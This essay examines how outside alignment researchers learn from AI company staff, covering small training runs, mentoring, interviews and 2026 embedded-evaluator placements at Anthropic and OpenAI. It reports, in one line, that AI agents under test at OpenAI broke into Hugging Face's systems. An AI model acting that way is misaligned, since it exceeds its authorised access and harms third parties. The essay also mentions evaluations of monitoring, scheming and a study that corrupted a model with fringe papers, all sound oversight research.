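
An academic alignment researcher could measure how a company's model behaves now by using it as any customer can, but she couldn't find out from outside how often users ask unanswerable questions. She should ask company staff about things like this before she claims that her method would work on a deployed model.

1. How often does this problem come up in real use, and in what kind of conversation?
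2. Has anyone at the company tried something similar? Hugging Face says that published reports only show what worked, so she may be repeating a failure that nobody wrote up.
3. At which stage of training would the method go in, and what comes after it? Hugging Face teaches its models first from examples, then from preferences between answers and then by reinforcement learning. Later training could undo what her examples taught.
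4. What do the company's training conversations look like? Hugging Face found that a seemingly minor choice of chat template, the markup that separates the speakers, could affect scores on later tests. A deployed model may also have long standing instructions and tools to use, and her 5,000 short examples had neither.
5. Which other abilities must not get worse, and by how much? Hugging Face adopts a change only after testing shows that it brings a benefit without hurting performance beyond an agreed limit.
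6. Could somebody run the method on the company's own model? When Hugging Face tests changes at this stage of training, it almost never uses a different base model, because it finds behaviour "too model-dependent".
7. Would somebody have to repeat the work for every new model, and how long would it take?

The sixth question matters most. If people who train models for a living don't trust a test run on a different model from the deployed one, then a result from an open model is a reason to try the method on the deployed model, but not much evidence that it will work there.

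Anyone could copy this list, but using the answers takes some fluency. A staff member might answer the third question by saying that reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The academic would then need to know to ask how that training scores "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, so the training would teach the model to go back to guessing.

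Staff may refuse to answer some of these questions for commercial reasons. She can then publish a narrower claim, that the method works on this model at this size, and say which assumptions about deployed models she couldn't check. She can also repeat the experiment on models of different sizes, using a family such as Alibaba's Qwen3, which includes several models between 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters. If the benefit shrinks steadily as the models grow, she has reason to doubt it would hold for a much larger one. If it doesn't shrink, that is somewhat encouraging, though the step from her largest model to a frontier model may be bigger than any step she tested.

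A modest claim may also be more persuasive. Collins and colleagues observe that scientists who champion an approach often insist that it is simple and ready to apply, and that everyone else's ideas will fail. They also observe that experienced managers learn when to discount such claims, as managers of AI research presumably have.

### What a small training run teaches

Academics can also get closer to company practice by training a model from scratch. The cheapest complete way to do this is probably *nanochat* (2025), a small codebase by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. It covers the main stages, from splitting text into tokens to chatting with the finished model. In January 2026, Karpathy reported needing about three hours and $73 to train a model that beat GPT-2, which cost OpenAI roughly $43,000 to train in 2019 (quoted in Willison, 2026). By March, a contributor had cut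 this to two hours and $48.

Hugging Face's 3-billion-parameter model is a more serious undertaking, and took 24 days to train on 384 H100s, according to *SmolLM3*. Ai2's Olmo 3 models are larger, at 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* announced their release along with the training data, code, training logs and copies of the models saved during training. A third-party summary, also titled *Olmo 3*, gives about 56 days on 1,024 H100s and an estimated $2.75 million for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Wolfe's *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* gives the same number of chips. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 chips and hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computation.

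| Model | Size | Chips | Time | Cost of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanochat, March 2026 | About as capable as GPT-2 | 8 | 2 hours | $48 |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion parameters | 384 | 24 days | About $440,000 (inferred) |
| Olmo 3, reasoning model | 32 billion parameters | 1,024 | 56 days | $2.75 million (estimate) |
| A frontier model in 2025 | Usually secret | Over 100,000 | Varies | Hundreds of millions of dollars |

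The estimate for Olmo 3 works out to $2 per chip per hour, and the SmolLM3 figure in the table uses the same price. At that rate, the estimate seems to cover only chip rental during the main run, not salaries or earlier trial runs. Few academics could pay for either of the middle two runs in the table, but a nanochat run costs less than many textbooks.

But someone who only runs nanochat's script will learn little, because the user chooses the number of layers in the model and the code works out all the other settings. Karpathy's own way of working teaches more. He changes something in the code, retrains a 12-layer model in about five minutes, checks whether the change helped, and repeats. In the project's public record of improvements, for example, three rounds of changes cut training time from 3.04 hours to 2.02, and most of the saving came from switching to a different training dataset.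 Hugging Face likewise considers the choice of data by far the most influential part of training, although newcomers are drawn to model design.

Practice on this scale teaches people to change one thing at a time, compare results with a baseline and distrust differences that might be noise. Hugging Face found that one long-document test was so noisy that repeating the same training with a different random starting point changed the score. People also learn to examine the model as well as its scores. Hugging Face's staff chatted with a half-finished model and discovered that a bug had deleted every system message (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) from the training data. A researcher with these skills has contributory expertise in training small models and is better placed to follow a conversation about large ones.

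Some problems appear only in bigger runs. Hugging Face had to restart training SmolLM3 after a trillion tokens, about a tenth of the run. A bug in how the staff split the model across several chips had given half of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) the wrong starting values. The training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, looked fine. The staff noticed because the model was doing worse than they expected on other tests, and because they could compare it with saved copies of its predecessor. A researcher training on one chip doesn't have to split the model, so she can't encounter this bug or have to decide whether to throw away roughly two days' work by 384 chips or carry on with a damaged model.

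Sudden jumps in the loss become more frequent as models grow, and Hugging Face says nobody fully understands why. Large clusters also break down, so its staff tracked temperatures, memory use and speed throughout the run. The danger for academics is that changes that look promising in a small test sometimes fail in a large run.

Results from small training runs can mislead researchers about larger models. Hugging Face reports that training on scientific papers doesn't produce stronger models and can harm small ones. A researcher who had seen this harm in a small model might warn a company against using papers to train a much larger one, where the effect could be weaker or absent. To find out, she would need to ask somebody who had tried it at that scale.

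Hugging Face calls training a "learning-by-doing discipline" and says that a team that trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one that trains a model every year. This is close to Collins's view of tacit knowledge, but Hugging Face has reason to encourage people to train models. The company also says that two or three people with enough chips could now do the main training of a model like Meta's Llama 3. If frontier companies need only somewhat larger groups, most of their employees have never done this work either, and an academic who has trained several small models may know more about it than many of them.

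Open projects are likely to grow. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) announced that new Nvidia machines had started running in May, under a $152 million award from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia. But the award is less than one frontier model cost in 2025, and no open project can show an academic how a company chooses between delaying a launch and releasing a model with a known fault, because staff make that choice in meetings.

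### Inside or outside the companies

Some researchers conclude that they should join a company. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many feel they have to be in industry to work on state-of-the-art models, and that work without access to those models can seem less relevant. Adam Gleave, who founded the non-profit FAR.AI, said that academic computer science isn't structured to support training at the scale of those models. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and compared three months at the frontier with three years elsewhere.

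The case for joining is stronger than these remarks suggest, because an employee could answer most of the seven questions in a few days. She could run her method on the company's own model, check whether later training undid it and ask a colleague why the last attempt failed. She would also learn which problems staff had already solved and which they had given up on, so she would spend less time on methods that nobody needed. An academic might take a year to find out the same things, and by then the company would probably have replaced the model.

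However, Krueger was describing a feeling he didn't fully endorse, and Gleave and Hobbhahn both run organisations outside the companies. Gleave's point is about money and Hobbhahn's is about the pace of publishing, so a well-funded non-profit could address at least part of both. Transformer also reports that some company employees say they have little more access to models than academics do. A job at a company therefore doesn't guarantee the experience that would make it worth taking, and anyone considering one should ask which models and teams they would work with.

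People who prefer to stay outside frontier companies often cite freedom. An anonymous former OpenAI employee described the company's review of publications as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. He said that most of their comments were about how the work would look, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to pass review. This affects expertise as well as morale, since people don't become expert in questions they avoid. This is one person's account of one company, though, and universities also discourage some projects, for example because researchers need results before a grant runs out.

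Company culture also changes. Jacob Hilton, who now runs the non-profit Alignment Research Center, worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and felt relatively well insulated from its commercial side. He thinks that would probably be different now, so his experience is a poor guide to what a new recruit would learn there.

Another reason to stay outside the companies is that outsiders may know things that company staff don't. Transformer reports that some researchers who study language processing complain about newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's calculations. They say these newcomers often reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic conferences and journals. Transformer also quotes a group of researchers who compared studies of AI "scheming", in which a model supposedly deceives people to pursue its own goals, with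 studies of ape language from 50 years ago. The group thought that a small, close community of researchers who expected to find scheming could easily over-interpret what models did, as the earlier researchers had with apes. Here too, skill from one field applies in another, but this time the AI researchers would benefit from learning a second field's language.

These criticisms also apply to non-profits. Transformer's main complaint is that AI safety researchers at companies and non-profits share friends, funders and assumptions, so someone who leaves a company for a nearby non-profit doesn't gain a different point of view. Someone trained in linguistics or primatology might have one, but she would need to understand how researchers test models before she could say exactly where a study went wrong.

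The remaining argument is openness. Ai2 says that researchers without a model's weights, training data and methods are "left studying a black box". Ai2 has an interest in saying this because it builds open models, but the point is sound. With the copies of Olmo 3 saved during training, an academic can find the stage at which an unwanted behavior appeared, look at the data from that stage and retrain the model without it. A company's staff could do the same with their own model, but nobody outside the company could repeat the experiment or catch a mistake in it.

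Both sides can be right because they have different work in mind. A researcher who wants a company to use her method in next year's commercial models needs to work with that company's model or find an employee who will, and company experience would help her a great deal. Someone who wants to know how a behaviour arises, or whether other researchers are fooling themselves, may do better with an open model and training that few company staff have. It is still unclear how well results from open models carry over to deployed ones. Companies could help by publishing how often outside methods worked on their own models and how often they failed, but no such count seems to exist.

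## Learning from outside the companies

Researchers who stay outside the frontier companies can still learn how company staff talk about their work. Most newcomers will read first, then get to know practitioners, then look for one who will supervise them. Small training runs help at every stage because people who have tried something themselves have more to ask about.

### Reading

Companies publish a good deal about their models. The system card released with a new model describes the tests that staff ran and the risks they found. Technical reports describe how staff built the model, but usually leave out the most valuable details. Engineers also give recorded interviews that can last for hours. These come closest to conversation, because an engineer speaking freely may mention a failed attempt that would never get into a report.

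Reading teaches the vocabulary, the order of events and each company's official argument. A few weeks is probably enough to read the recent documents on one subject. Once new documents contain few unfamiliar terms, more reading will add little, but the reader still won't know which documents practitioners take seriously.

Joseph Weber's 1996 paper on gravitational waves and gamma-ray bursts shows why. Collins asked scientists in the field about it and found that he was the only person who had read it. Weber's credibility had fallen so low that nobody felt a need to look for the mistake. In 2015 Collins and his colleagues found that the paper still passed the automatic screening on the main website where physicists post their papers. Collins writes that it looks to outsiders like a potential Nobel-prize-winning contribution.

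Collins and Evans use Weber's paper to set a minimum standard for interactional expertise in gravitational-wave physics. Someone who meets it would know, without a formal explanation, that specialists disregard the paper, while someone with only primary source knowledge would not. An AI equivalent might be a paper on a well-known training method that companies have given up because it fails on large models. The paper could be entirely accurate and still mislead a reader about what companies do. An outsider can ask practitioners which famous papers their team ignores, and why. The reason matters because it may be a failed experiment or just a low opinion of the university the paper came from.

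Access to a company's private documents would not solve this, because an outsider would not know many of the people who wrote them. When LIGO detected its first gravitational wave in September 2015, Collins was receiving the physicists' internal emails. He saved 104 from the first two days, written by 45 people, of whom he knew roughly 20. A few years earlier he would have known about 40. He told one physicist that he found an argument very weird. The physicist agreed, but said it was "perhaps not so weird considering it was from" a particular colleague. Collins didn't know the colleague, so he learned little about the argument from the remark.

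Failure at this stage is easy to miss. A reader has failed if they can follow an argument, such as the one between Collins and Barish, but can't think of the next question.

### The laser that nobody could copy from paper

The classic evidence that contact matters comes from the TEA laser. Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) recounts how Collins looked around the University of Essex laboratories in 1970 for a master's thesis subject and chose a group that was trying to copy a new type of laser. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) followed the same laser through a set of laboratories. The misplaced capacitor is the best-known part of the story, but the original study deals more with how people passed on the knowledge.

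A Canadian defence laboratory first ran a TEA laser in 1968 and kept it secret until 1970. By the summer of 1971 Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He did this by asking each laboratory who else was working on it. When he checked his list by other methods, a questionnaire to every physics department in the country found three of the seven, a search of grant applications found four, and a search for papers citing the original work found only one. Someone who relied on reading would have missed most of the people worth talking to, as well as what they knew.

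Nobody Collins spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, although several had tried. Those who succeeded did so after visiting or phoning a laboratory that had a working laser, or after one laboratory's staff spent time at another. They often had to go back or phone again after the first visit.

Some of the gaps in the papers were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article always contains enough to show you have done something "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it". But scientists who wanted to help also left things out, because they didn't know what mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the curved shape of the laser's electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining. Another laboratory found the machining impossible. A British group had filed its electrodes roughly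 to shape using templates, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the groups could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to one another.

Better instructions did not remove the need for contact either. A later article gave scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American university laboratory that decided to follow it began by phoning the authors to check the measurements. After the call, the staff decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium.

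Collins admitted that the laser was probably unusually suitable for his argument, because the field was new and much of the skill was visible in objects. He also accepted that somebody might yet build one from written sources alone. Software differs from lasers because anyone can download Karpathy's nanochat and run it without meeting him, whereas each laboratory had to make its own electrodes. Written instructions therefore probably take an AI researcher further than they took the laser builders. The laser study applies better to what staff don't put into code, such as how they decide that a training run has gone wrong.

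### Getting into the conversation

Scientists who wanted to keep something back seldom refused a visit. Nearly everyone told Collins that people could look around whenever they liked. They usually answered questions without volunteering anything, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask would learn very little. One scientist described this as telling "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Scientists admitted to the tactic only when Collins questioned them in technical detail.

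Reading helps a newcomer ask company engineers better questions. If she asks an engineer at a workshop how the company trains its models, she will probably hear what is already in the technical report. If she asks whether later reinforcement learning tends to undo a particular kind of safety training, she may get an informative answer, or at least learn that the subject is sensitive.

Some sources were more open than others. The most helpful British laboratory, which Collins calls Grimbledon, was well ahead of the universities and had the least to fear from them. Another laboratory let Collins see apparatus that it had hidden from a visiting scientist, presumably because he wasn't a competitor. Outside AI researchers don't compete with companies either, so staff may be more open with them. But these researchers can embarrass a company in print, and its staff may worry about that more than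 about a rival.

Nearly every laboratory also preferred to help people who had something to offer in return. Half of the twelve links through which laboratories learned to build the laser followed earlier exchanges about other equipment. One came about because a scientist had been best man to somebody in another department of the laboratory he wanted help from. The only link that began with a letter looked fragile until student placements strengthened it. An outsider should therefore offer something useful, such as a fault found in a public benchmark or an explanation of how a regulator is likely to read a company's report, rather than send a cold email asking for an hour of someone's time.

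Workshops last only a few days, so they're better for meeting people than for learning from them. Slight acquaintances can still matter. Collins drew on the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who argued that loose contacts carry ideas between groups better than close friends do, because close friends tend to know the same people. A workshop has failed if the newcomer hears only the prepared talks and leaves with nobody to write to.

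A shared office provides unplanned conversation, which a workshop can't. METR's staff, who share a building with company employees, probably hear about many problems long before anyone writes them up. People who share an office for years may also come to share assumptions, so someone who learns there should keep a few contacts elsewhere.

Interviews are easier to arrange, but Collins's career suggests that they aren't enough to produce fluency. He did eight interviews with gravitational-wave scientists in 1972 and 14 in 1975 and 1976. They led to the paper that secured his career and contributed to a book, but he became fluent only later, when he was meeting the physicists constantly. An analyst could write a good report on AI companies after two dozen interviews and still be unable to judge a technical dispute between two of the people interviewed. Going back to the same people helps, because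 the interviewer can skip the basics and ask what has changed.

Former employees have more time to talk and less need to defend the company, but most have signed confidentiality agreements that still apply after they leave. These generally protect particular secrets, such as an unpublished training method, but not general skills. Questions about judgement are therefore usually safer than questions about specific methods. For example, an interviewer might ask what the person would check first if a model suddenly got worse at maths, and let them decide what they can say. When a former employee declines to answer, the interviewer often can't tell whether the agreement forbids it or the person never knew the answer.

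Former employees also vary in what they can teach. Every laboratory that taught another to build the laser had built a working one itself. Twice, scientists tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both attempts failed. Collins, who had built nothing, was able to correct Gary Sanders about the source of the noise in the TAMA detector because he was passing on a fact to somebody who already understood detectors, while the laser builders needed a skill. Similarly, a former policy employee could explain how a company decided to delay a release, but would be a poor teacher of how to run an evaluation.

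Conversations with practitioners aren't working if the practitioners keep explaining the basics or say only what is already public. Never hearing them disagree with one another is also a bad sign, because practitioners in any active field have disagreements.

### Working under a mentor

Four of the twelve laser links involved people moving temporarily, whether for a fellowship, a student placement or work at the laboratory that had the laser. Mentoring programmes in AI safety provide some of the same contact without a job at a company. The Berkeley-based programme MATS matches newcomers with experienced researchers, some of them company employees, who supervise a project for about three months. Anthropic has run a fellowship in which its staff mentor outsiders for several months.

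A mentor has a reason to explain things that an interviewee would leave out, because the newcomer's mistakes are partly the mentor's problem. A newcomer who shows a mentor a surprising result may hear that it's probably a bug, and then learn how the mentor guessed. But participants mostly work with open models or ones that any customer can use, so they learn how company staff think without seeing the systems that staff work on. A temporary placement inside a company can give them more access to those systems.

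Good evidence on whether such programmes work is hard to get because they choose their participants. GovAI runs three-month fellowships with mentors who mostly work outside the companies. About 60% of former fellows had a longer-term job in the field a year later, but people who get through such a competitive selection might well have found one anyway. A fairer test, though still one of careers rather than fluency, would compare the last applicants admitted with the first rejected. If 60% of the first group and 50% of the second found jobs in the field, the fellowship would have added about ten percentage points.

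A finished paper doesn't prove fluency, since the mentor may have chosen the question and rewritten the conclusions. The newcomer should be able to explain which experiments the mentor advised against and why.

Co-authorship has the same weakness, even among equals. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fringe physics papers could corrupt a language model's answers. Two physics professors chose the papers and wrote the questions, two other authors set up the model, and Collins conceived the project and wrote the first draft. The authors who weren't physicists say they couldn't have told the corrupted answers from the sound ones without the physicists' help. This is surprising in Collins's case, given his record in gravitational-wave physics, but perhaps their statement applies mainly to the paper's other topic, a constant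 of atomic physics. Dividing the work produced a paper but didn't give every author the judgement behind it. An outsider who wants to learn from a co-author at a company should ask to sit in on the arguments about the results, and not just send in a section.

### How long it takes

Collins and Evans contrast Collins's ten years of fairly intense exposure with the more usual one or two years of fieldwork. In his busiest years, Collins saw more of the physicists than of any other group, including his fellow sociologists. Collins and Evans don't say that ten years is the minimum, but they ask anyone who claims interactional expertise to state how long they spent among the specialists and how deeply they were involved.

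Suppose Collins spent 40 days a year at the physicists' meetings, or 400 days over the decade. An analyst who talks with company staff one day a month would need about 33 years to match that. Someone who worked in an office with company staff 200 days a year would need two years. Counting days is crude, because Collins met people from the whole field, while the office might contain three engineers from one company. But it shows why frequent contact matters more than the number of years someone has followed AI.

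An outsider with less time can choose a narrower subject. By 2015 Collins had lost so much of his knowledge of the instruments that a second edition of his long book on building the detectors would have been difficult. But he was writing about how physicists confirm a detection once a signal appears, which required narrower knowledge that he had built up for an earlier book. He could fill technical gaps with a few emails or a short conversation. He felt the loss of his knowledge of the people involved most, because their competence and biases take years to learn.

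This suggests choosing a subject that few people work on. Thousands of people work on training frontier models, and most of them can't discuss their work. Only about 30 people across several companies might work on deciding whether a test for dangerous abilities is good enough, and some of them speak at workshops. An outsider who talked to each of them twice a year would have slightly more than one conversation a week, and could learn whose judgement the others trusted.

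One or two years might be enough for a subject of that size, though nobody seems to have tested this. Collins's case is weak evidence for it because his narrow knowledge rested on decades of wider contact. A newcomer who starts narrow may not notice when something outside the subject, such as a change in how companies train their models, has made the tests less reliable.

### Talking to a language model

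A language model can answer basic questions at any hour, as many times as a researcher needs, and isn't bound by a confidentiality agreement. Collins's theory might even seem to favour learning from one, since language models are trained mostly on language. Collins accepts in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024) that recent models go through something much closer to human socialisation than older programs did.

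But he denies that learning from the internet is the same as socialisation. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books. One had the wrong title and date, one apparently didn't exist, and two were altered versions of other people's books. The models have improved since 2023, so this example is weak evidence about current ones.

The argument he makes with Thorne should last longer. Collins and Thorne hold that scientists form new knowledge mostly by talking within closed groups, and that language models "cannot or do not currently access" this talk. The difference between "cannot" and "do not" matters, because models can already get some speech from transcripts of podcasts and conference talks, and a company could train one on its own staff's messages. But engineers speak more carefully on a podcast than at lunch, and an outsider probably wouldn't get access to a model trained on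 staff messages. Collins's trouble with the LIGO emails also suggests that messages mean less to a reader who doesn't know who wrote them.

Collins and Thorne's other evidence comes from the Monty Hall problem, in which a game show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant does better by switching to the third. In 2023 ChatGPT failed an altered version of the puzzle, but a year or so later language models were getting it right. Collins and Thorne attribute this to what people had written about the puzzle in the meantime, or to manual corrections, rather than to better reasoning. They then invented their own version, which models and people answered very differently, and predicted that the models would soon catch up in the same way. This prediction makes their explanation hard to test, because they could explain any later success as copying.

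On either account, the risk is greatest where practitioners have written little, so a newcomer doesn't need to settle that dispute. Collins and Thorne also describe "overshadowing", in which a model gives the usual answer to a slightly changed question because the familiar version is discussed so much more. For example, if the doors in the Monty Hall puzzle were made of glass, the usual advice to switch would make no sense. Someone who asks a model about an unusual training method could get a good answer about the usual one, and might not notice.

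Collins and colleagues looked for errors of this kind in physics. They asked several models to write a paper on a supposed LIGO discovery, the merger of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses with a neutron star of 10. Only one or two answers pointed out that a neutron star can't exceed about 2.5 solar masses, and none pointed out that the signal's frequency would be too low for LIGO to detect. The request was a little unfair, since it presented the discovery as a fact and asked only for a paper, and Collins and colleagues concede that devising it took considerable expertise. But newcomers often build a false assumption into a question without knowing it, and they need a practitioner who will interrupt them.

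The same paper shows how easily the choice of reading can distort a model's answers. The physicists spent about ten hours picking ten papers on gravitational waves from viXra, a website for alternative science. Their colleagues uploaded these to a custom version of ChatGPT and told it to treat them as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. On six basic questions, the two physicists gave ordinary ChatGPT between 6 and 10 marks out of 10 and the altered version no more than 2.

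The paper warns about deliberate manipulation, and its results also show that the ordinary model did well on settled science. But a newcomer could do something similar by accident. Many people upload a pile of papers and ask a model to answer from them. A newcomer who doesn't yet know which papers specialists ignore might include the AI equivalent of Weber's, and the model would give it as much weight as the rest.

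Models are therefore most useful before and after a conversation with a practitioner. A newcomer can use one beforehand to learn the vocabulary and draft questions, and afterward to go over anything she didn't follow. If she has been relying on a model to learn current practice, she could take ten of its answers to someone who does the work and ask which are out of date.

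## Learning on a temporary placement inside a company

An embedded evaluator works temporarily inside an AI company, with access to its systems and staff, but is employed by another organisation. This is the closest an outside researcher can come to Collins's fieldwork, because the evaluator talks with practitioners every day without becoming one of them.

Companies agreed to several such placements in 2026, partly under pressure. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access."

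Collins could email any physicist he liked and keep going back for decades. An embedded evaluator's hosts usually have a lot of influence over how long the stay lasts, which staff the evaluator meets and what the evaluator can publish, and these terms largely determine what the evaluator can learn.

### What the companies agreed to

Early in 2026, David Rein of METR spent three weeks stress-testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. METR (2026) describes his access as substantial and says Anthropic made staff available throughout to answer questions and comment on his work. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an Anthropic employee started the collaboration. This probably helped, since at least one person at the company wanted Rein there.

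OpenAI admitted two groups over the summer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the six days one group spent on OpenAI's premises investigating the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. They had two days at first, and OpenAI then invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

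METR and Redwood also each sent one researcher to assess OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. The assessment ran from 21 July to 11 August. Reuters reports that the researchers saw internal code and documentation and met some technical staff. METR's publication list confirms the number of researchers and the three-week length.

In September Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, although Rein had already worked there in much the same way. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. METR's larger placement followed on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

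Anthropic is creating three tiers of outside evaluator. SecureBio, the biology non-profit, is in the lowest, where evaluators study narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact some details. METR is in the top tier, with employee-like access and similar publication rights.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the announcements at length. Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates models, will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, and the interpretability company Goodfire will help monitor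 and debug training runs. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo's team has six people, and both he and Mother Jones report that it will stay for four months.

| Placement | People | Length | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, early 2026 | 1 | 3 weeks | Staff answered questions and gave feedback | METR published an account |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, Hugging Face investigation | 3 | 6 days | One employee acted as technical contact | Public report, with redactions by OpenAI |
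| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | 2 | 3 weeks | Some technical staff, with an escort on site | Broad summary only |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | 6 | No end date reported | Anthropic encourages staff to treat them as colleagues | No company veto, but narrow redactions |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Not reported | Not reported | More limited access than METR | More limited rights than METR |
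| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | Staff whom OpenAI approves | Two reports, with redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Not reported | 6 weeks, with about 8 more planned | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | Nothing on models that OpenAI keeps internal |
| METR at OpenAI, from November | Not reported | Not reported | None listed | Findings, with redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not reported | Not reported | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Some findings |

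### Time and scope

No study seems to have measured what embedded evaluators learn from company staff. The placement terms show only which conversations could happen, and any claim about what evaluators would learn from those conversations is inferred from Collins's work.

Three weeks was probably enough for Rein to learn how the systems he was testing fitted together, what worried the people who ran them and whom to contact afterwards. He could probably discover a misunderstanding the same day, which an outside reviewer who sends a company written questions usually can't. But he would not have been there long enough to watch staff make decisions that take months, such as whether to change course during a long training run. He was also studying only part of Anthropic's monitoring, so the stay would have taught him little about how the company trains models.

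The Hugging Face investigators had less time and a great deal of material, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that the agents' judgement was significantly worse than a human researcher's, and Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Relying on the agents made the findings less reliable and probably reduced what the investigators learned. Someone who reads records beside the engineer who runs the system learns which oddities are normal there, but summaries seldom mention them. However, three visits may have taught the investigators more than six consecutive days would have, because between visits they could work out what they had misunderstood and prepare better questions. The laser builders also often needed a second visit.

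Apollo's four months give each person about 85 working days, enough to follow a project from its plan to its results and perhaps to hear staff change their minds. The six team members will meet different staff and can compare notes, but none of them will understand OpenAI as well as one person would after 510 days there, the team's combined total.

METR's October placement at Anthropic is the closest to Collins's fieldwork. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The six researchers can hear a complaint over lunch, ask an engineer why her team dropped a test, and come back a week later with another question. They can also learn which of the company's documents its staff take seriously.

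It is less clear how much they can learn about model design. Reuters describes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits to METR. UA.News reports that Anthropic can remove these same categories of information from METR's publications. METR's staff will struggle to follow conversations that depend on the architecture if they can't see it at all, but if they can see it and just can't publish it, the restriction doesn't limit what they learn.

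Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and to miss whatever they don't reach. His concern is fair, but the METR staff would probably become fluent faster if they left some documents unread and spent the time with the people who wrote them. Doing so would increase the risk of missing something.

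A narrow subject is easier to learn in a short stay. Transluce has six weeks to judge whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough and broad enough. Its staff already evaluate models, so they mainly need to learn how OpenAI uses its tests. But OpenAI doesn't plan to tell them how the results affect decisions to release models until a second stay of about eight weeks in early 2027. Until then, if an engineer told Transluce that a test was weak, Transluce might not know whether anyone relied on it.

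METR's November agreement with OpenAI gives it saved versions of one model, records of the model's attempts at tasks and the monitoring records for that run. Within those limits, METR can set its own priorities. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than METR's proposal for such assessments, which ideally included the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would have. METR therefore has generous terms at one company and narrow ones at another. Comparing what its two teams misunderstand would be a useful but rough test of how much access matters, because the teams and companies also differ in other ways.

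Goodfire's researchers may learn the most about training itself, because they will work on OpenAI's training runs alongside the staff responsible. Helping someone solve a problem usually teaches more than interviewing them about it, and might give Goodfire some contributory expertise in training large models. But OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. An outsider who helps her hosts will probably learn more from them, but she also becomes harder to distinguish from an employee.

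### Approved staff

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI chooses which employees the team can talk to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An evaluator could use introductions, as Collins did among the laser builders, to find the engineer who knows why a test keeps failing, but OpenAI would have to agree to each new introduction.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that employees "help you find your blind spots". She said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to them. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, lists discussions with researchers and engineers among the things assessors may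 receive, depending on what each evaluation needs. The detailed terms include such discussions for Apollo and Transluce, which is consistent with Von Arx's count.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the approved list, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Choosing staff in advance is reasonable up to a point, since most employees would know nothing about the subject and a company has secrets unrelated to safety. But it also lets a company leave out employees who disagree with its official account, who may be the ones an evaluator most needs to hear from.

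Von Arx also objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Collins could watch the LIGO physicists argue by reading their internal emails, even when he didn't know them. Slack messages would show evaluators what staff asked each other before they had settled on the answers they give in interviews.

The researchers METR and Redwood sent to OpenAI in July had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. An escort who understands the work may be a visitor's best teacher. But other employees may say less in front of an escort, and an escorted visitor has fewer chance conversations.

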